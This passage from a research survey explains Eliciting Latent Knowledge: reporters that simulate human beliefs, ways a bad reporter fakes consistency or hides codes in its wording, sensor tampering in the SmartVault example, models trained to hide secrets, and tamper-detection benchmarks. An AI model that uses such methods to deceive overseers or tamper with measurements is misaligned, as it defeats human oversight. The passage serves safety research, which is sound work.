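The two reporters differ only in the last row, and the developers can't use it for training because they don't know the right answer. If they included it by accident, people would label it "yes", and training would penalise the direct translator for being right. Christiano and colleagues think careful labelling could make such mistakes rare. They mainly worry that the two reporters would have the same training loss even if people never made a mistake.

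### Which reporter is easier to learn?

When two reporters fit the data equally well, the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. This bias might seem to favour the direct translator, because the predictor has already computed where the diamond is and the translator only has to look this up, while the human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason.

Looking up the answer in the predictor's model is easy if the predictor's concepts resemble ours. Suppose people sort the diamond's location into "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country", while the predictor records what is at every point in space. The translator can search the points for the diamond and pick the matching description. But the two sets of concepts might differ much more than this. Christiano and colleagues call such a difference an ontology mismatch, and it can make translation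 harder than simulating a person.

One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they explain the counts by a few kinds of object, such as one that stays still and one that moves diagonally. A human simulator needs the rules people use for these objects, while a direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up each one. If the objects were a thousand times larger, the patterns would take about a thousand times as long to specify, but people's rules for how the objects move would grow much less.

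A predictor that represents the world as atoms, while people think about objects such as diamonds, would be a simple case of mismatched concepts. Christiano and colleagues are more worried about messy cases, in which a network uses concepts that people have no words for. In 2021 they couldn't say whether matching the network's concepts to people's made up 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK or 5%.

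### The pointers problem

The overseers care about the diamond rather than the video, so they can't avoid translation by asking only about the video. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that human values concern latent variables in people's own models of the world. For example, the owner wants the diamond to be on its pedestal, but she never observes its location directly. She infers it to explain what she sees.

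Wentworth's pointers problem is to find what such a variable corresponds to in the world or in another model. The owner can't transfer her concept of a diamond to the AI. Her examples may fit "diamond" and "looks like a diamond to her" equally well, and a description of what she wants may match the wrong latent state, as in Hibbard's proposal. A direct translator would solve this problem for the vault by connecting her concept to the right part of the latent state.

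Some human concepts may not exactly match anything in the world. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and who question an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI could reasonably answer that miasma was present, since something real produces the pattern that people attribute to miasma. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the AI should answer that there was no miasma, even though people would suspect it. Christiano and colleagues set most such borderline cases aside and want correct answers to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

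### Better training data

Christiano and colleagues test a proposal by looking for any possible world, however unlikely, in which it would produce a bad reporter. A counterexample therefore shows that the proposal could fail, not that it would fail on present models. They chose this standard because they feared that methods that work on today's systems might stop working soon after AI surpassed people, leaving little time to find new ones.

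*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* first looks for data that would separate the two reporters. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws and she exploits one of them. The people watching may think of only a few others and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates them will get the label wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more patient person, who checks all 100 flaws, will pass this test, even though it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

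The developers could then use AI assistants to teach people that physics. This plan fails if training knowledge into a network takes far fewer resources than having any assistant explain it to people. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less compute than training one to explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

A third proposal is to search for the new model of the world that would let people predict the videos best, and have them adopt it. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so people using it couldn't label the diamond as safe or stolen.

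In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its early 2022 contest announcement, the Alignment Research Center suspected that better data alone could not solve ELK. It expected that training would have to depend on the reporter's internal structure as well as its answers.

### Penalising the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties of this kind:

| Penalise a reporter for | Why this might favour the direct translator | How a bad reporter could escape |
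|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning | Translating from a large, unfamiliar predictor may be more complex still |
| Computing time | The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done | Simulating a person may be quick compared with reading a huge predictor |
| Using late stages of the prediction | The human simulator needs the finished video | It may be clear what people will believe before it is clear what is true |
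| Working with many different predictors | The human simulator needs only a video, which any predictor supplies | It can check for the intended predictor and talk nonsense with any other |

A third reason is that a model can sometimes predict what people will believe before it can predict the truth. Suppose a robber rigs the camera and will then take the diamond only if he is sure nobody can tell. When he rigs the camera, it is still uncertain whether he will steal the diamond, but people will certainly believe that it is safe. A reporter that earns a better score for answering early can say "safe" at once.

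These ways around the penalties don't show that the penalties are useless. The penalty on computing time came closest to working, because Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of questions would be hard enough to make translation the faster method.

### A simulated human can be consistent too

Another proposal compares a reporter's answers across many cases. The vault might tamper with the camera in the same way on two nearly identical nights, with the edge of the screen visible on only one of them. If the reporter mentions tampering only on that night, it is probably a human simulator. The reporter also has no information about which other cases the overseers will compare, so it would have trouble keeping its answers consistent with them.

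In one example, an AI normally has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that it shows a diamond after he has taken it. Some of the AI's plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this corrupts the camera and raises the chance of tampering to 49%. People notice the memory access but don't know what it does. Under these plans, the diamond appears safe about half the time. A simulated person finds a successful defence and tampering equally likely explanations for this, and once she accepts one, she doesn't need the other.

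| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond defended | Both | Both, if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | 6% |

Tampering and a successful defence can both happen in the vault. Taken together, the human simulator's answers suggest that they can't, so the overseers could penalise this pattern even if each answer looked reasonable on its own.

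A bad reporter can start from the simulated person's answers, search for suspicious patterns and adjust the answers until the patterns disappear, without changing the predicted video. To choose the adjustments, it has to find out where people's expectations about the video are wrong. Consulting the full predictor for this would take a lot of compute, but a model only twice as large as the human model might be good enough. If the predictor were a trillion times larger than the human model, faking consistency would take far less compute than translating.

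Christiano and colleagues also give a more general reason to expect such cheating. If no false set of answers could pass the checks, the checks alone would determine the truth. But choosing between consistent stories usually takes something more, such as a preference for simple explanations that have worked before. This is the alternative systems objection in a new setting. The human simulator also has an advantage, because its answers come from the same human model of the world as the overseers' checks. Christiano and colleagues say their argument is far from conclusive, and some check might still make it harder to lie consistently than to translate.

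Agreement between reporters has a similar weakness. If the developers train many reporters and keep those that agree, they may keep the human simulators, which all give the answer a person would give. Christiano and colleagues say that in practice they would instead train varied reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them mentioned tampering. A human simulator would not be expected to report tampering that people can't see, so a single reporter that disagrees may be the one translating what the model knows. This approach stops working if the developers train reporters to raise alarms or to disagree for the sake of it.

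### The prize entries

The contest drew 197 proposals. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth \$274,000 in total. A proposal could win by surviving every counterexample published so far, even if the judges could think of a new one.

Several entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary. The video is the same whether the diamond is safe or has been stolen behind a perfect screen, so the human simulator must give the same answer in both cases, while the direct translator gives different answers.

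The reporter that defeats this proposal uses the latent state as a random seed. Suppose 1,000 videos look the same, and a thief has taken the diamond in 100 of them. A person watching any of the videos would put the chance of theft at 5%. The reporter turns each latent state into an arbitrary number and answers "stolen" for the 5% of states with the lowest numbers. Its answers vary with the latent state and match people's beliefs about how common theft is. But only about five of its 50 reports of theft are right, and it misses about 95 of the 100 thefts.

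A more promising group of entries rewarded the reporter for giving answers that help a second AI, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's internal activity. Random answers are much less useful, but a reporter could also help the second AI by hiding a code in its choice of words. The developers could block the simplest codes by allowing only short, consistent answers. The reporter could then hide its message in facts that no observation settles, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Overseers could avoid such remote questions, but whenever tampering is possible, observations can't settle many facts about the vault itself either.

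Sam Marks proposed that small changes in the world should produce small changes in the reporter's answers. Imagine a series of thefts in which the robber raises the screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives similar answers throughout. The human simulator reports every theft until the screen moves too fast to see, then reports that the diamond is safe. However, it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" changes its latent state only slightly but changes its beliefs a lot, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

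### Asking why the answers are consistent

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about a different approach, examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond in the room to still be there a minute later. The direct translator's answers meet this expectation because the predictor represents a diamond that stays put, while the human simulator's answers meet it because the simulator searches for answers people would find plausible. If overseers could trace the reason, they could tell the reporters apart even when all the answers matched.

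The report was vague about what a "reason" is, and ARC later studied that question. From late 2022, ARC worked on heuristic arguments, which are meant to explain a network's behaviour without the certainty of a proof. One intended use is mechanistic anomaly detection. The overseers would explain why the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond on ordinary nights, then check whether the same explanation holds for a new plan. If the plan put a screen in front of the camera, the explanation would no longer hold, and they could reject the plan without translating any of the predictor's knowledge. The method would need to distinguish a screen from harmless changes, such as a new lamp.

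### Models with planted secrets

Other researchers have studied an easier problem by training a model to hide a fact and then trying to extract it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of a nine-billion-parameter language model to play the word game Taboo. Each version gave hints about one secret word but never said it. The word didn't appear in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

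| Method | Share of secret words found within ten tries |
|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% |
| Asking with prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% |
| Playing three turns, then starting the model's answer for it | 70% |
| Reading the five likeliest words from a middle-to-late layer | 75% |
| Having another model guess from the hints | 95% |

The best method was to play the game, so this test was a poor measure of how well anyone can extract knowledge that a model's behaviour does not reveal.

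Later that year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) added two kinds of secret. One set of models acted on the user's gender while denying any knowledge of it, and another followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The models usually refused to answer direct questions. Writing the start of the model's reply for it, for example "My secret is:", worked more than 90% of the time on both new secrets. Nearly every method failed on Taboo, apparently because training had suppressed one English word, but asking for the word in another language helped.

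Methods that read the model's internal activity worked less well than writing the start of its reply for it. A model can refuse without thinking about its secret, so there may be little to read at that moment. These methods looked much better on Taboo in an earlier draft of the paper, but for that draft the researchers had trained the models on almost nothing except the secret, which left unnaturally strong traces of it throughout the network.

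The closest thing to ELK's reporter is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a text was positive in tone. They then asked it about secrets planted in models. The oracle found 21% of the Taboo words and 59% of the encoded instructions, compared with 4% and 52% for the best earlier method of reading internal activity. The models' replies didn't give the secrets away, so an oracle that only reconstructed the text and answered like someone reading it should have failed. This is modest evidence that training on easy questions can carry over to information that no reader of the text has.

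Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model it has to question can make it perform much worse. When the questioned models had been trained only to give hints about a secret word, an oracle trained on the original, secret-free model named the word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and to 35% for those trained on models with the same secret. A simple classifier could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so they had received the information but learned to leave it out of their answers. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about their secret.

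Planted secrets may also be unusually easy to find, because researchers add them in one short round of training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) therefore studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to avoid politically sensitive topics. These models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests, for example, but occasionally give true ones, so they must have some of the knowledge. One model revealed 26% of the relevant facts over ten answers to each question, and 73% after the researchers trained it to be honest about unrelated subjects. None of their techniques removed every false answer.

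These models are more realistic, but they differ from the vault in ways that make the task easier. The hidden facts are already in human concepts, so there is no ontology mismatch. The researchers could also grade the answers, because they had a list of more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model. Some of the best techniques also seem to work by disrupting the model's ability to hide what it knows. Filling its context with earlier questions and answers helped, even when these had nothing to do with truthfulness. A censored model sometimes gives the true answer anyway, and such methods make it do so more often. A human simulator may never have learned to put the predictor's knowledge into words, in which case disrupting it would not produce the true answer.

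## Can consistency checks alone recover what a model knows?

The vault's overseers can't check whether they have extracted what the model knows, as researchers can when they have planted a secret in a model themselves, so they want a method that works without being given any correct answers. Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation, and it usually means searching for answers that are consistent with one another. They hope that a model's knowledge follows rules of logic and probability that few other things inside the model follow.

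### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced an influential early version, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It has four steps:

1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run both texts through a language model and record its internal activity.
3. Subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word alone doesn't tell them apart.
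4. Train a probe, a very small classifier that reads this activity, to give each text a probability of being true.

If the probe gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, training minimises

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probability axioms require. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5.

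On average over ten sets of questions and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model did not fall. They also noticed that correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the extra text may have confused this model, and the drop may not show that it had knowledge it did not report.

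The loss also doesn't determine which answer is true, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout fits equally well, as it did in Thagard's theory of coherence. Burns and colleagues scored the more accurate of the two readings. Identifying that reading requires correct labels, though they describe a way to choose that in principle needs no labels.

### Somebody else's beliefs pass the same test

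Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that CCS's consistency test is far too easy to pass. Suppose a text mentions a speaker called Alice, who thinks that whales are fish. One probe tracks the truth and another tracks what Alice believes:

| Question | Truth probe, "Yes" / "No" | Alice probe, "Yes" / "No" | Loss for each probe |
|---|---|---|---|
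| Are cats mammals? | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 |
| Are whales fish? | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 |

On the whale question, the Alice probe's loss is $[1 - (1 - 0)]^2 + \min(1, 0)^2 = 0$, the same as the truth probe's. More generally, any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question achieves zero loss, because setting $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ makes both terms zero. This is true even if the rule is whether the question contains the letter "w".

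Alice's probe can even have a lower loss than one that accurately reports the model's beliefs. If the model is only 70% sure that whales aren't fish, an accurate probe gives 0.3 and 0.7, and its loss is 0.09. Alice has no doubts, so her probe's loss is zero.

The theorem proves that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple probe can represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this by adding "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the last word. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone named Alice about each review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

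In a third experiment, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies and did well on everything else. They differed from the other probes only in their random starting values.

These probes may not have been detecting Alice's beliefs themselves. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in the film experiment, a probe could get the same results by checking whether the two opinions in the prompt used the same word. In either case, the probe had found something other than the review's sentiment.

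Consistency may have contributed little to CCS's success. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that doesn't use consistency, finds the direction in which the paired texts differ most. In the original experiments by Burns and colleagues, it was right 70.1% of the time, barely less often than CCS. Both methods seem to pick out whatever is most prominent in the model's activity, which is often the truth on ordinary test questions.

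*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes handling distractions like the extra words by grouping similar pairs of texts and subtracting each group's average, which should cancel the difference between "banana" texts and "shed" texts. This addresses prominence, but adding more consistency rules would not rule out Alice's beliefs. A language model that predicts people's writing well has to represent what they believe, and a sensible person's beliefs satisfy most of the rules that knowledge satisfies. The human simulator could pass consistency checks for the same reason.

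Burns suggested that only a few features would pass the consistency checks, so people could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because it is useful for a model trained on internet text to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to overcome this with a stronger kind of coherence. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

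$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I(D),$$

where $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions and $\alpha$ is a weight, initially 50. The first part measures mutual support, as judged by a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and a similar pair about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the score works:

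| Labelling | Probability of each label, given the others | Weighted sum of logs | Contradictions, counted both ways | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Lying and cheating are more harmless | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| All four statements are true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

Calling everything true gets the best score, because a long run of "true" makes the next "true" easy to predict. The penalty for contradictions is too small to prevent this. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so their search repairs contradictions before it calculates the score:

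1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds likeliest given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of relabelling the two examples and keep the best.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

The last rule helps the search escape from a poor set of labels. Without the logical constraints, the search almost always gave every example the same label on a task that compared chatbot responses, but this rarely happened on questions about common misconceptions. The constraints are quite weak. For mathematics, they require only that two different answers to one problem can't both be true, so the search could still label every answer false.

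The constraints don't separate the first two rows of the table either, since both are free of contradictions. The first wins because the pretrained model already associates "harmless" with honesty. This association plays the same role as data priority in Thagard's theory, and the model learned it from human-written text.

Wen and colleagues then trained models on the labels that the search produced:

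| Task | CCS | Training on ICM labels | Training on labels from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to mathematics problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human annotator per example) |

ICM was also about 80% accurate at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. Training on correct labels did about as well, while human annotators were right 60% of the time. In a larger test, Wen and colleagues trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with ICM labels and one with Anthropic's human labels. The two scored about the same on average, though the ICM assistant was worse at mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic model scored them, so the result measures how well the assistants matched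 that model's standards.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had not already learned to judge poems by that standard and consistency could not supply it.

### Simpler methods come close

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested how much of this success depends on ICM's search. They first put a few examples with random labels in the prompt, which alone closed 53% to 93% of the gap between the model's unaided accuracy and its accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. The random labels carry no information about the right answers, so they must help mainly by showing the model what kind of task it is.

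A second method used the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next, and corrected logical contradictions between rounds. It closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Training models on such labels instead of putting them in the prompt closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap.

Those results used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly ten percentage points more. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, or collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training runs teach the model something new. A small set of labels may only need to bring out an ability the model already has, while a large set of correct labels also contains facts the model lacks.

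They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the chatbot task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Finding the peak in order to stop there would require correct labels. On the questions about misconceptions, they found that the consistency rule used the correct labels, because it required two answers to the same question to get the same label whenever their correct labels matched. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question about Europe's largest city that doesn't host a national government, so the rule requires them to get the same label. A model that knows London is a capital can then mark Saint Petersburg wrong without knowing how large it is. The 90.9% result on that task is therefore not a clean test of learning without labels.

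### Coherence as compression

If these methods work without labels, the information has to come from somewhere. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that it comes from the data the model absorbed in pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ as

$$\chi = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_k \mid a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}),$$

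which is the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set. With the sign reversed, it is roughly the number of bits needed to write the answers down in a code designed around that model. Searching for coherent answers therefore means searching for answers that the model can compress well. ICM optimises a close relative of this quantity, in which each answer depends on all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

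In their example, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. Another 35% have mustard on their burgers, half of them with ketchup on their chips and half with something else. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, but mayonnaise on both takes 1.74 bits to describe, while mustard with ketchup takes 2.51. Choosing answers by coherence gives the most common combination, which can differ from the most common answer to each question.

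Consistency checks can help to expose lies. Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-5 for honest and deliberately misleading solutions to mathematics problems, and had a tiny model judge them. The judge rated the misleading solutions as more probable when it assessed them one at a time, but the honest ones fitted together better when compared with other solutions on related topics. The judge could thus detect a sign of deception in problems far beyond its ability, although it remains unclear whether this would work on lies that a model had learned to tell on its own.

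Qiu and colleagues also prove a theorem about training that combines $N$ correct labels with a preference for compressible answers. The preference can use any prior distribution over sets of answers. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, accuracy stays above a lower bound that is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that distribution.

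The theorem requires $\log_2(1/\delta)$ to be much larger than the number of bits needed to describe the answers under the prior. If that number is 100, we might take $\log_2(1/\delta)$ to be 1,000, so the guarantee covers all but one outcome in $2^{1000}$. With $N$ correct labels, this lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about $\sqrt{2 \times 1000 / N}$. For 2,000 labels the reduction is 100 percentage points, which makes the guarantee empty, and getting it down to 10 points takes 200,000 labels. Qiu and colleagues say that this is a worst-case result and doesn't show coherence to be the best method in practice. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that coherence can work as well without a separate set of correct labels.

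The condition on the prior matters most when the pretraining data share an error. Suppose ten questions all depend on one point that 80% of the relevant texts get wrong, and each text answers each question consistently with its position on that point 95% of the time. A model that predicted these texts perfectly would give the ten mistaken answers a probability of $0.8 \times 0.95^{10}$, or 0.48, and the ten correct answers only 0.12. The mistaken set takes 1.1 bits to describe and the correct set 3.1, so a search for coherence would select the mistaken set. Adding more questions about the same point leaves the two-bit difference unchanged, but one verified answer would change the odds from 4 to 1 in favour of the mistaken view to almost 5 to 1 against it.

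Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method might find a coherent conspiracy theory. They reply that most such theories contradict the pretraining data and so take more bits to describe. This is a good answer for eccentric errors, but widely shared errors, like truths, fit much of the data and so take fewer bits to describe. Qiu and colleagues add that false ideologies in history have usually become incoherent as new observations came in. Like BonJour's defence, this one relies on outside input, which a search over a fixed set of questions doesn't receive. They leave open whether the information from pretraining is enough to single out the right answers.

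### Stress tests

Most test questions in this research have favoured consistency methods. In the usual benchmarks, truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets without these advantages. They tested CCS, PCA and the simple method of reusing a model's predictions, which they used as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute.

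They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which means training a model on easy tasks that people can check and relying on the result to carry over to harder ones. The easy task was to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger.

**Prominent features other than truth.** The researchers took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and marked one solution in each pair at random. When the mark was a character agreeing with the solution, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

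Naturally occurring features caused more trouble. When the prompt asked whether politicians' claims were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. On comments from a news site, most methods' labels matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked only whether a comment was sexually explicit.

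**Unbalanced data.** Overseers who look for sabotage will mostly have examples of harmless behaviour. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of computer commands, using training sets that were 99% or 100% safe. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. Easy-to-hard generalisation scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. No other method scored above 0.75 with either model.

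The subtraction step in CCS is one reason to expect trouble. CCS subtracts the average from the texts ending in "Yes", and separately from those ending in "No", to remove the effect of the last word. If every training example is correct, all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false, so the subtraction also removes the difference between true and false. CCS and PCA did become much worse on mathematics when all the training solutions were correct. But they did as well as usual, or better, when all the solutions were wrong, which this explanation doesn't predict.

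The researchers mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, on which a good method should have been unsure. Every method was about as confident on politics as on mathematics, or more so. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by the same researchers, reports that reusing the model's predictions led it to classify all politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels are highly consistent with one another, but they don't answer a question of fact.

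Canavan and colleagues hoped two remedies would help. The first was to combine up to 256 probes, in case the most prominent feature was wrong but a less prominent one was right. They weighted the probes either by their agreement with the group or by their accuracy on the easy task. The second was to train a single probe on the CCS loss and the easy task together, so that the easy task would exclude irrelevant features. No method was reliable across all three challenges. Combining PCA probes, for example, avoided the political distraction but failed on the comments from the news site.

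These experiments used Llama 3.1 models, which judged statements without writing out any reasoning, and did not test methods that retrain the whole model. Newer systems might do better, but overseers would have trouble finding out, because they use these methods when they have no correct answers to check the results against. A method that had sorted claims by political leaning would return confident, consistent labels and give no sign that anything was wrong.

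### Resistance to Dutch books as a definition of understanding

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proposes defining understanding in terms of consistency. On this definition, a model understands a set of terms to the degree that nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting against its probabilities for related claims. The bettor may combine only a limited number of claims, since checking all of them would take too much computation. The definition also requires the model to give the same probability when someone puts the same question in a different form.

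Ordinary training can violate this last requirement. For example, a corpus might have two authors who disagree about a claim and write in different styles. A model that predicts the corpus perfectly might give the claim a probability of 0.7 in the first author's style and 0.3 in the second's. A bettor who sells the model a $1 bet on the claim at 70 cents and buys one back at 30 makes 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. More text of the same kind doesn't help, because the style is evidence of who is writing.

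Dragonevskiy trained a small language model with a penalty equal to the bettor's best profit. Contradictions between statements and their negations almost disappeared, but in two of the four runs the model became consistent by assigning probabilities that no longer tracked which statements were true. Some of the collapsed models gave every statement a probability near 0.5, and others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the facts.

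Adding a penalty for inaccuracy on claims with known answers largely fixed this. Over ten runs, the typical profit from betting on a claim and its negation was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for models trained only on the task, and accuracy on facts was slightly higher. With the known-answer penalty alone, the profit was 0.118, but answers did not agree more across different forms of the same question, so the betting penalty was responsible for the improvement in agreement.

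This is too weak as a definition of understanding. Dragonevskiy concedes that a consistent flat-earther would lose nothing to such a bettor, and that the proposal doesn't address grounding. Alice would pass too if her beliefs were consistent. A low score can also hide overconfidence. A seven-billion-parameter model looked nearly free of contradictions on the main measure, but it was almost certain about nearly everything.

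The measure is more useful for finding faults. The same seven-billion-parameter model gave consistent answers about capital cities, but on the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers the typical guaranteed profit was between 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. Overseers could find these contradictions without knowing the true heights or lengths.

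## What kinds of outside evidence keep a model tied to the world?

Contradictory answers about a mountain's height show overseers that a model is unreliable, but finding the true height takes a survey of the mountain. The vault's owners also need evidence from outside the model. They can get it in several ways, which help with different failures:

| Evidence | Failures it can address | What it assumes |
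|---|---|---|
| More sensor data | False picture | The fact makes a difference to some reading |
| Trusted measurements on some cases | False picture, false report | What works on those cases also works on the rest |
| Channels with separate errors | False picture, false report | The model can't influence all of them |
| Random inspections and experiments | All three, if rewards depend on the results | The model can't tell which cases the overseers will check |
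| Readings of the model's internals | False report | The model has the information, and the method still works on new cases |

### More sensor data

More footage from quiet nights does little, since it can't separate the diamond model from the image model.

A different kind of sensor can help, but not automatically. Suppose the owners put a scale under the pedestal. It reads a few grams more when the diamond is there, which is also when the camera shows one. A model can therefore predict the weight from the image without having a latent state for the diamond itself. This stops working when an accident separates the two readings. If the lamp fails, for example, the image goes black but the weight stays the same, so the model has to keep track of something the camera can't see in order to predict the weight.

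Extra sensors can correct a false picture, as long as their readings sometimes disagree. But if the AI's reward depends on those readings, it can gain reward by faking the reading of an added sensor, such as a scale, too.

### Trusted measurements on some cases

A trusted measurement is an observation that overseers have reason to believe the model cannot influence. Even a few can be valuable, as when about 174 true answers were enough to show when self-training on mathematics should stop. But overseers can often get trusted measurements only in simple situations, and they need a detector that also works in complicated ones.

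In 2023, Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this idea in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. One of their four datasets represents the SmartVault as short Python programs. In each program, a list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, and a protector and a robber each take a few actions. Three measurements then check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. In one example, the robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate one because a rock of equal hardness remains and the protector has rewritten the code behind the shine and printing measurements.

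The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs, built from simple actions that never cause tampering, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all the measurements were positive although the diamond was gone. In another 40%, they were positive and the diamond was there. The researchers knew which were which but withheld this from the detection methods. They first trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a tampering detector.

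Their most successful method uses cases where tampering seems to have affected only some of the measurements. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered. The researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activity to distinguish these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where all the measurements were positive. They scored it by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random genuine case ranks above a random tampered one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 0.93 on the diamond programs, and another, designed to detect anything unusual about untrusted cases, scored 0.91. The researchers could also choose a cutoff without labels. When they aimed to let through 5% of the tampered cases, 3.8% got past the first probe and 3.5% got past the second.

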